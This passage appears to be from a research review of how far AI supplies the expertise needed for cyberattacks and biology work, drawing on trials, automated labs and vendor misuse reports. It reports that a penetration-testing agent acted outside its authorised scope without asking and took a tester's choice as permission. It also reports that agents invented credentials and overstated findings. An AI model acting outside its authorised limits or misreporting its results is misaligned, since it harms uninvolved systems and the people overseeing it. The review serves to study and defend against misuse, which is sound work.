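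The size of the original gap is unclear too. Elsewhere, the paper gives average rates without AI of 0.08 for experts and 0.06 for novices, and the novice rate conflicts with the 0.04 above. These rates probably mix the conditions with and without AI, because the scores reported alongside them match the averages across all 96 explanations from both conditions.

A high understanding rate doesn't always mean a deep understanding. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes and stops has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns 6 points in 80 minutes has a rate of 0.075. An attacker who has weeks would care more about the score than the rate.

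How much AI helped depended heavily on the kind of code. Programs often contain standard routines, such as common methods of compressing or encoding data, whose designs anyone can look up. AI gave these routines suitable names 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for people. On the rest of the code, AI managed 57 per cent and people 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts with AI got through several standard routines more than twice as fast, but spent at least three times as long on two pieces of custom code. Overall, they gained almost nothing from using AI. Recognising a standard routine largely takes factual knowledge, which AI supplied well, but AI helped much less with custom code, which takes more judgement.

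### False alarms

Three participants used the AI tool's feature for finding security flaws and then reported a flaw that did not exist. Each spent more than twice the average time on the code in question. Participants who used the feature more tended to understand the programs less well. Using it may have hindered their understanding, but someone who is stuck also has more reason to ask the AI where the flaw is.

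EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, overstates the problem when it claims in an online summary that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false ideas in about 20 per cent of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, but ten of those came from people working without AI. Only the three imaginary flaws are clearly attributable to AI. False alarms were rare but wasted a lot of effort, because checking whether a suspected flaw is real takes the same judgement as finding one.

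The most successful participants tended to ask the AI about a piece of code when they first opened it and then continue on their own. The ten best performers averaged 1.7 requests for each piece of code they asked about, compared with 3.4 for the ten worst. Naming parts of a program by hand was associated with better understanding, but having the AI insert names was not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes a person commit to an idea of what the code does. People who already understood the code may also have found it easier to name.

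The participants could read the programs but not run them, and they used models that are now very old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finding that AI helps novices read code is likely to hold for newer models, but it is much less certain that experts would still gain little.

### Experienced testers with an agent

A November 2026 study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to doubt it. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. They matched participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network. Participants could reach its outer section from the internet but had to break in further to reach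 the internal sections. Security experts awarded each confirmed weakness between 1 and 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the same agent once on its own.

| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of assets with a confirmed weakness | 5.70 | 2.55 | – |
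| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |

AI raised typical performance a great deal. The tester with AI outscored the partner without it in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. But AI did not match everything the best people could do. The highest score came from someone without AI, and testers without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, including 11 that the experts rated high or critical.

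Thirteen of the 20 participants in each arm had sustained or extensive experience, so AI helps people who already have the relevant skills. This fits SecurityBrief UK's March 2026 report that elite teams gained most in the Hack The Box contest. Possible reasons for the contrast with Basque and colleagues' experts are that this study's model was newer, that it could run tools itself, and that an open-ended search rewards trying many things in a day. The study can't show whether AI substituted for experience, because Yu and colleagues don't report separate results for more and less experienced testers.

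AI users' reports contained more false claims. Reviewers rejected 26 per cent of the weaknesses AI users reported, compared with about 19 per cent for testers without AI. AI users also reported three times as many weaknesses, so they had about five rejected claims per person, compared with one or two for testers without AI. Some reports described a suspected weakness as a successful break-in, and one attributed a real result to the wrong machine.

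### What the human testers contributed

The agent working alone scored more than the average tester who used it, but did not reach the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI can get further together than either can alone. The comparison with unaided testers is good evidence that AI helps people get further. The comparison with the agent does not settle whether the testers added anything to what it could do alone, because it rests on a single run. Even if they added nothing, an agent with a 65 per cent chance of reaching the network would fail in about one run out of three. Twenty runs of the agent alone would have made this a much stronger test.

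The session records are better evidence of what people contributed. The researchers identified 1,131 interventions by testers and classified each by its purpose, though some had more than one.

| Purpose of the intervention | Share |
|---|---|
| Steering: choosing a target, method, priority or next step | 48% |
| Restricting or stopping the agent | 21% |
| Giving it information | 17% |
| Approving its proposal | 17% |
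| Asking for information or a check | 13% |
| Correcting a mistake | 4% |

Testers left most of the technical work to the agent, so AI supplied much of the tool use and code fluency. The testers mainly supplied domain judgement about where to spend limited time. In one session, the agent reported that it had run out of options. The tester told it to search more widely, and it then reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. When the agent worked alone, it kept returning to a target where it made plenty of minor progress but found no way in. One tester abandoned the same target when progress stalled, and got in elsewhere.

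The 48 per cent figure probably overstates how much original direction people gave. More than half of all interventions came after the agent had paused for a reply. Steering often meant choosing from options the agent had proposed, which takes judgement, but less than coming up with the options. After 55 per cent of steering instructions, the agent continued on the same path.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Of two testers whose agents did about the same amount of processing, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Intervening may improve results, but a successful session also gives the tester more decisions to make, so the correlation doesn't show how much a passive user would gain by intervening more.

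Testers using AI also tended to follow the same route: 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in at the same point. Two of the three unaided testers who succeeded used a different route, which none of the AI users managed to exploit. If this holds more generally, attackers who rely on the same model may resemble one another more than skilled attackers do, and fixing one common weakness would stop more of them. The trial used only one practice network and one model, which is not enough to establish this.

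### Actions outside the authorised scope

The researchers told every participant which systems they were allowed to test. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI went outside those limits at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. The AI group took 505 actions outside the limits, and the group without AI took 8. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the AI group's total, but the difference in how many people went outside the limits remains clear without them.

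Testers with AI got further into the network, so they may have had more opportunities to act outside the permitted limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent working alone took 73 such actions without reaching the internal network. In several sessions, the agent moved on to forbidden systems without asking. In another, it offered a forbidden network as one of several options, and when the tester selected it, the agent treated this as permission, even after recognising that the network was outside the original limits.

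Keeping to a task's limits is part of domain judgement, and here AI made the shortage of that judgement worse. The agent did not reliably retain the limits, and the testers knew them but could not or did not check every action. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing limits through technical controls on the network instead of relying on instructions or supervision.

A criminal has no authorised scope to respect, so this failure would not stop an attack. It still matters to a threat model, because an attacker who cannot control an agent may damage systems they did not intend to target. Unplanned activity might also make the attack easier to notice, although the study did not test detection.

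### Skill in using AI

The evidence on novices also raises the question of how much skill it takes to get useful help from AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift, but the researchers could see how people used it by reading 2,299 messages.

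Before the contest, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the entire challenge and ask for a solution. When the AI suggested a command, people typically ran it and returned the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. A security expert who reviewed some of the sessions thought these users were merely passing messages between the AI and the computer.

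This worked on easier challenges. On harder ones, people with little security knowledge got stuck refining approaches that could not work, which the researchers call "rabbit holes". Some repeatedly submitted the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which succeeded 13 per cent of the time, about half the usual rate for novices. Stronger participants told the AI what they had noticed and suspected, which supplied the judgement needed to choose a direction.

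Tang and colleagues found that 64 per cent of people with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those with little of either, 85 per cent solved at most one challenge. The researchers take this as a sign that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had solved with AI. Anyone with a high count has also practised security, so the study can't separate the effect of AI skill from that of security practice. The group sizes also don't match the paper's table of participants, which is another reason to treat the percentages as rough.

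In Basque and colleagues' study, by contrast, experience with AI made no detectable difference to how quickly people understood the programs. This may be because of the interface. Participants mostly clicked buttons that sent requests written by the researchers, and only 5 per cent of requests were free conversation, whereas Tang and colleagues' participants had to write their own requests. A well-designed tool may therefore remove much of the need for skill at getting useful answers from a model, and a trial that uses a plain chatbot may underestimate what the same model could do for a novice with such a tool.

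People with little AI experience made up about half of Tang and colleagues' participants but received 91 per cent of the refusals. If that is typical, safeguards slow down the least experienced users most. This is useful against novices, but counting refusals in a trial of novices would overstate how much safeguards hinder more experienced users.

The best autonomous agent in the contest would have placed second among the human teams, using a model that the participants also had. Its developers later had it retry the five challenges it had failed, and with occasional human help it solved two more, which would have put it first. In one of these, a person with relevant experience stopped it from repeating a step that could not work, supplied a missing file and told it to examine more of the code. Because the developers already knew where the agent had failed, such help looks easier to give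 than it would be during a real attempt. Still, the help was brief and consisted mostly of recognising a dead end, much like the steering in the penetration tests.

### The findings by component

| Component | What AI seems to have supplied | What still held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Basic concepts and recognition of standard code | Not knowing what to ask |
| Code fluency | Much of what novices needed to read small programs; most of the programming in the penetration tests | Long or custom code, at least with older models |
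| Tool use | First steps with a chatbot; most routine operation with an agent | Work that the agent's tools did not support |
| Domain judgement | Possible next steps | Choosing between them, abandoning dead ends, recognising false claims and respecting limits |
| Cross-platform knowledge | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Only Basque and colleagues compared skilled and unskilled people with and without AI on a task close to a single component, so the case for substitution is strongest for reading code. The evidence for tool use comes from observing an agent do the work for people who mostly knew how to do it themselves. For domain judgement, it comes from participants' actions and mistakes during their sessions. No trial has supplied good judgement to a random half of participants to see how much it helps.

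None of these trials isolates cross-platform knowledge. The penetration tests counted the assets on which testers found weaknesses, and the practice network contained several kinds of system, but the count depended mostly on whether a tester got into the internal network. Testers with AI found weaknesses on more than twice as many assets, almost entirely because a larger share of them got in. Among testers who got in, those with AI averaged 7.77 assets and those without averaged 8.00. Among testers who did not, the averages were 1.86 with AI and 1.59 without.

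AI may still have helped testers work across a wider range of systems. The three unaided testers who got in were probably among the best in their group. The 13 who got in with AI must have included more ordinary testers, yet these covered about as many assets each as the unaided three. This would be expected if AI made up for narrower experience, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison, and some of the assets were the same kind of system.

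Other evidence is even less direct. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper on activity in a security competition, reports more participation in categories where novices had seldom succeeded, and identifies AI as the most likely main cause. AI may be helping people attempt unfamiliar subjects, but higher participation does not show that they succeed. In Yu and colleagues' survey of people with penetration-testing experience, 40 per cent of those who used AI named its handling of complex environments as one of their most frequent problems. This suggests that AI's wide knowledge of individual systems does not always help when several are connected.

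A direct test would give specialists in one kind of system two tasks of similar difficulty, one on their own system and one on a system they had never used. Half of the specialists would have AI. If AI supplied cross-platform knowledge, the gap in performance between the two tasks would be smaller for the specialists who had it. The trial would not need a separate group of generalists, because each specialist would attempt both tasks.

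## AI agents that operate the tools themselves

A chatbot can tell a school science club how to combine the files from its three data loggers, but a club member still has to install the software, run the script, notice the error message and paste it back into the conversation. An agent can do these steps itself. It plans a step, runs a command and uses the result to choose the next step, until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. The same model can therefore replace different components of expertise depending on whether people use it as a chatbot or as an agent.

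| Component | What the person still does with a chatbot | What the person still does with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Asks the right question and picks out the useful part of the answer | States the goal |
| Tool use | Installs and runs the tools and reports what happened | Installs the agent and steps in when its tools don't suit the task |
| Code fluency | Runs the code and describes any errors | Little, unless the code is wrong in a way the agent doesn't detect |
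| Domain judgement | Chooses among suggestions and decides when to give up | Chooses the goal, spots dead ends and checks the results |
| Hands-on skill | All physical work | All physical work, unless the agent controls a robot |

An agent also reduces the user's need for persistence, because it continues after an error even if the person would have given up. The chatbots in RAND's trial, by contrast, may have helped novices partly by motivating them, as Aguirre and colleagues suspected.

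### RAND's challenges, repeated with an agent

In the follow-up that RAND published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly everyone using a chatbot had failed, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model use. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

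On these tasks, the agent replaced tool use and code fluency, since someone who supplies only a simple prompt contributes neither. The agent must also have supplied the necessary facts and whatever judgement the challenges required. The person still had to install Claude Code and recognise when it was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become less of a barrier, partly because a chatbot can guide a beginner through it.

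They conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now solve these challenges. That is likely, but researchers ran the agent in this test, and a novice might not notice a stalled process or know what to do about it. A small trial would show whether novices can solve the challenges with the agent.

In one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made against the same target. That run is therefore a poor guide to how much time and money a fresh attempt would take. It also suggests that if defenders clean up only partly after a break-in, an agent may be able to continue where the earlier attacker stopped.

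Nobody was trying to detect or stop the attack, so the test can't show whether an agent would avoid notice or recover when a defender closed off its route. Either may take judgement that the challenges didn't require. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and they note that AI may strengthen defenders too. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The result makes this more plausible, but practice challenges contain weaknesses put there to be found, and a real system may not offer such a clear route.

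### The model or the interface?

RAND's two studies can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the newer models. Tang and colleagues' contest study comes closer, because they ran agents on three Claude models that participants could also use through a chat assistant. The table shows how many of the contest's 17 challenges each of four agents solved, given up to three attempts at each challenge.

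| Agent software | With Haiku 3.5 | With Opus 4.1 | With Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| First agent built for such contests | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second agent built for such contests | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 with the weakest software and 12 with the strongest, while Haiku 3.5 solved 3 with the strongest. Neither a good model nor good software achieved much without the other, so there may be no single answer to how much of RAND's result came from the interface.

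How far an agent can replace a person's skill at using tools depends on the tools it has. The two stronger agents could install tools when they needed them and enter commands directly. The agents built for contests had fixed tools or unfamiliar commands, and one failed the web challenges because its network tool couldn't maintain an interactive session. Even the commercial agent used its entire budget on one challenge trying to open a program that needed a display, which the machine didn't have.

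Participants using the chat assistant complained of flawed reasoning, invented facts and refusals. Tang and colleagues report that the agents did not have these problems with the same models, and conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. This fits Zhang and colleagues' biology results, in which models working alone often outscored the novices using them. But the comparison between people and agents is rough, because the chat assistant had some tools of its own and the human scoreboard doesn't represent chatbot users alone, since fewer than half of the contest's 95 participants were in the study.

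Anthropic found that in real misuse, the platform through which people reached its models, such as an agentic coding tool or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), had no bearing on how high-risk their actions were. The techniques they asked for did distinguish the highest-risk users. The platform finding is only weak evidence against the idea that the interface matters, because someone with API access can build an agent around the model, which makes the platform a poor guide to whether a person was using an agent.

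### Fixed goals and open ones

RAND's result also seems to conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, whose agent found 22 valid weaknesses on its own but never got into the internal network. Both teams used Claude Code, but Yu and colleagues ran it with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose that model partly because it would carry out authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions. A different model might have got further.

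The tasks also differed. The designers of a capture-the-flag challenge do some of the work that requires domain judgement by setting the goal in advance. In an open-ended test, the tester has to decide which systems deserve attention, how long to pursue a partial success and when the evidence is good enough to report. An agent that still has no flag has a clear sign that its approach isn't working, but an agent looking for weaknesses can keep finding minor ones in the same place, and each counts as progress.

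Some agents can handle open-ended goals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that an agent tested on an organisation's live network compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost. The study was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and participants had at most ten hours of active work, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. In a real attack, those blocks might have ended the attempt or forced the attacker to find another way in.

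### Coding skill or knowledge of the subject?

If an agent can do most of the technical work, the person's understanding of the problem may matter more than their ability to program. The largest study of this question, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), concerns ordinary, harmless work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model classified each transcript by the user's occupation (where possible), their expertise in the task and whether they had succeeded. A verified success also required firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation.

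On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The table compares success rates by occupation and by expertise.

| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software-related occupations, sessions producing code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions producing code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
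| Intermediate users to experts at the task | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Working in software made a difference of five percentage points to verified success, while knowing the subject made one of 13 to 18. Under Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert at a Python task if they know exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce and notice when it gets one wrong. Most of the benefit of knowing the subject came from moving beyond novice level, and deep expertise added little more.

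Novices also found it harder to recover from problems. When their sessions ran into trouble, 19 per cent ended in failure without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice and about 12 in response to one from an expert. Experts may give instructions that the agent can follow for longer before it needs more guidance.

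The comparison by occupation is weaker evidence about code fluency than it appears, because lawyers who choose to install a coding agent may know more about programming than most lawyers, and people without coding skills may choose easier tasks. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much AI narrowed the gap. The gap would probably have been much larger than five points without AI, since many people outside software could not have written such programs.

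Another weakness of the comparison by expertise is that expertise and success were rated from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse, so a session that went badly for other reasons could have made the user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions involving similar work of similar estimated value, but this doesn't remove the problem.

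Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that the ratings reflect how well people explain a problem rather than how much they know about it. The ratings could reflect either, because the model based them on signs such as precise instructions and sensible requests for checks. If Thoughtworks is right, part of what Anthropic calls domain expertise is skill at prompting an AI, which people might learn faster than the subject itself.

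Sperisen and colleagues' agent succeeded without any subject knowledge from the user, but its challenges came with a set goal, while Claude Code's users had to decide what they wanted and judge whether they had got it. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's results. It also suggests that an attacker with an agent could more easily do without coding skill than without an understanding of the target. The evidence is indirect because Anthropic studied legitimate work. Later agents may also take over more of the planning.

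### Agents and biological software

Biologists also rely on specialised software, which can take a long time to learn. An agent that can run this software could remove that obstacle.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND assessment, tested whether seven agents could choose and operate biological software. The agents managed the initial interactions, which the researchers think could lower the expertise people need to use these programs. This is evidence that AI can replace some tool use. But getting a program to produce a design is much easier than knowing whether the design would work, and the researchers recommend testing agents' design abilities separately. They didn't test people using the agents, so how much the agents would help novices, if at all, remains unknown.

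### Models that direct laboratory work

An agent on a computer can't do the physical part of an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which people did that part. Working with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to improve a routine procedure in a harmless experimental system. In each round, the model proposed a batch of changes, and scientists tested them and uploaded the measurements. The model then used the best results to propose the next batch. Apart from answering clarifying questions, the scientists gave it no guidance.

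The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. The model supplied factual knowledge and much of the judgement about what to try next. Agents had handled such judgement poorly in Gamow Labs' test of real research decisions, but this task suited a model better because each experiment took only a day or two, its result could be judged by a single number, and people had already defined success, as they do in capture-the-flag challenges.

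Besides following instructions, the scientists chose the procedure and the measure of success, and they retested the most promising changes. The first results were single measurements, and many apparent improvements shrank on retesting. Someone without the experience to distrust a single good result might have built on an improvement that was largely due to chance.

The project also included a robot that could carry out a procedure written in ordinary language. An early improved version of the procedure outperformed the standard one by a factor of 2.4 when people carried out both, and by 2.1 when the robot did. But the robot's yields were about a tenth of the scientists'. The robot could therefore show which version was better, but it was a poor substitute for skilled scientists if the aim was to produce as much as possible. OpenAI lists liquid-handling precision, temperature control and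 the details of cell handling as areas for improvement.

In a later project, automated equipment ran the experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, reports that a model connected to an automated laboratory cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. For someone using a laboratory like this, access matters much more than hands-on skill.

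### AutoDNA and the people behind it

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives agents a larger share of the work. Its builders described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026) explains in the China Science Daily report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that several specialised agents work together on a request, searching the literature, choosing materials, designing the experiment, writing the code, running the instruments, analysing the results and revising the plan if necessary. In one demonstration, the system used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and recover it accurately.

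AutoDNA's builders gave its agents a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to control it. Users don't need to know how to work the many different machines, partly because the builders put that knowledge into the system beforehand.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) lists other work that people still did: building and configuring the laboratory, preparing reagents, restocking supplies, dealing with a few equipment failures and interpreting some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the system depends on human expertise even when the person requesting an experiment has none. A novice might therefore benefit from a laboratory that skilled staff maintain, but would have much more trouble building one. The *Nature* study didn't measure how much a novice could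 achieve with the system.

People may also have to check an automated laboratory's results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how researchers reported in 2023 that an automated materials laboratory, the A-Lab, had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected their paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

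AutoDNA runs the agents' instrument code in a simulation before using it on the equipment. This can catch the kind of mistake an experienced operator would notice, such as taking a measurement before loading the sample, but it doesn't check whether an experiment is safe. Turner recommends screening experiments before they run and testing what users can do with the complete system. A test of the model's written answers would miss the physical work the equipment can do for users.

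## What real cyberattacks show about the skills AI supplied

Real attacks are a useful check on trials, in which researchers choose the participants, the target and the time limit. Real attackers make these choices themselves and can drop a difficult target for an easier one, although nobody knows how the same people would have done without AI. The findings from attacks and trials are largely consistent. Attackers used AI to write programs and operate tools, and the least skilled got stuck when something unexpected happened. But in 2026 some attackers also used AI to exploit software flaws that nobody had reported before, which is harder to explain if AI only saves labour.

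### An attacker who could not depart from the plan

The most informative case is described in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into and out of a network, in over 55 countries. The attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a server that anyone could reach, so AWS's investigators could read the attacker's notes on what had worked and what had failed.

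AWS judged that without AI, the attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but little more. Using at least two commercial AI services, the attacker produced detailed attack plans and a collection of programs that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second identity check, so no newly discovered flaw was needed. The attacker then copied complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backups, possibly to prepare for demanding a ransom.

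The notes also record repeated failures against up-to-date systems. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan, could not work out why an attempt had failed, and usually moved on to an easier target. AI supplied facts, code fluency and much of the tool use, but did not make up for the attacker's lack of judgement. The attacker once gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further, which suggests they felt they lacked that judgement.

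Moving on from a well-defended target is weak evidence of low skill, since an expert might do the same when there are plenty of easy ones. The failed attempts and the quality of the code are better evidence. The attacker's main program worked but broke in unusual cases, which AWS considers typical of AI-written code that nobody has refined. Someone fluent in code would probably have fixed those failures.

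### Coding work by people who could not code

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to develop and market several versions of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic classed the case as "no-code malware". The criminal offered the programs on internet forums, where sales are evidence that buyers found them convincing but don't establish that they worked. The trials measure what AI users achieve themselves, so they miss what happens when those users sell their programs. AI has then in effect supplied code fluency to buyers who may never use AI.

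The same post describes a case of employment fraud that gives stronger evidence about code fluency. North Korean workers who could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English used Claude to pass technical interviews at technology companies and keep the jobs. Keeping a programming job means producing acceptable work week after week for an employer who doesn't know about the AI. Anthropic presumably inferred the workers' lack of skill from what they asked Claude, and a competent programmer may also ask basic questions to save time. Still, this is about as close as an incident comes to showing that AI replaced a component of expertise.

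### A state espionage campaign

The attackers in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 probably had considerable skill of their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and presents it as the first known case of its kind. A law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, reports that the campaign had about 30 targets and that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation on its own.

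That percentage describes how much of the labour AI did, not how much of the expertise it replaced. If the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions that success depended on, the operation still needed people who could make them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with other people who had misused Claude. Its range of techniques was ordinary, and it relied on freely available tools. It stood out for the software it had built around Claude, which let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The model therefore used the tools and made many moment-to-moment decisions, while people did the engineering that made this possible.

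The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But Claude invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret, according to the *November cyber roundup* (2025) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Somebody had to catch these errors, much as reviewers had to reject false claims in the penetration-testing trial. ICAEW also mentions a Google paper from about the same time, which concluded that existing AI tools were not very successful and were still being tested. Two leading AI companies thus gave quite different impressions of how far attackers had got.

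### New flaws and familiar methods in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. This was a software team's work, but the case doesn't establish how much of it the activist could have done without AI.

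The activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using Claude to write and correct the program that exploited it. Claude therefore supplied code fluency. It may also have supplied the domain judgement needed to notice the flaw, but it is unclear whether the activist or Claude found it.

Anthropic describes the model's part more fully in another case, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. The group had AI agents search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, even while its members were away. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group's laboratory tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. Two members were undergraduates with relevant training. Both were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive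 operations.

Anthropic nevertheless calls the attacks in its report familiar and says that none depended on an entirely new technique. Both statements can be true, because a previously unknown flaw can still belong to a well-known type. An organisation can prepare for familiar methods in general, but it can't install a fix for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so giving the AI more autonomy did not always lead to more harm. This fits the trials, in which experienced testers mainly steered their agents, but it fits less well with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's report makes a convincing case that AI increases the amount of work one person can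 do, but it has much weaker evidence about what the attackers knew beforehand.

### What 832 banned users asked for

Individual cases tend to be dramatic, so looking at a larger group helps. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The table shows how many of these accounts used Claude for some of the main purposes.

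| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84% |
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised system | 56% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most people wanted help with work they could prepare in advance, which mainly takes code fluency. Few used the model to move through a network, which requires decisions about a system they have only just entered. The model may have been less useful for such decisions, but it may also be that few people got that far or that those who did needed no help. Over the year, requests shifted somewhat from building tools towards work inside networks. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent, although the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

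The users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in that score (0.28 squared). All of these users had AI, so we can't tell how much skill would have mattered without it, or whether AI made skill less important. The score also measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. And someone who uses AI well may look more skilled than they are, which would make the correlation harder to interpret.

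### Evidence on cross-platform knowledge

The trials left open whether AI supplies working knowledge of many different systems. Anthropic's September report offers some evidence that it does. It describes criminals who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it examine the system, write the programs and keep trying. Anthropic says that very often they may not have understood the systems they had entered. The company concludes that an unusual or obscure setup no longer offers protection.

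This is the most direct evidence so far, because it concerns people succeeding in environments they apparently didn't know. But it rests on Anthropic's interpretation of their sessions, and the large numbers of victims add less support than they seem to. One intruder, whose agents did nearly all the work, took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations, all customers of the same software provider. Another attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one successful approach with small adjustments. The 600 firewalls in AWS's case were all the same brand, and that attacker repeatedly failed against non-standard systems.

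Guru and colleagues found comparatively few requests about the main cloud computing platforms, though one might expect people to need help with them. They also found that the median account used 16 attack techniques, which they think might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years ago. But someone can use many techniques against one kind of system. It would be more informative to count how many kinds of system each person got into and how many of those they had worked with before.

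### More attacks, but not new kinds of attack

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the increase extended across sectors. Attackers combined agent software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

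*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that, compared with unaided attackers, AI agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools offered only what a typical attacker could already obtain. The agency also said that the activity was easy to detect and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of it.

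If typical attackers already had access to the tools, AI probably added the skill or the time to use them. This suggests that AI supplied tool use and code fluency, with some breadth, rather than new technical insight. Searching exhaustively takes persistence more than expertise. Only attacks by people who previously lacked the skill would be evidence that AI replaced expertise. The agency's finding can't show how much of the rise came from them, because the same number would result if existing attackers each made more attempts.

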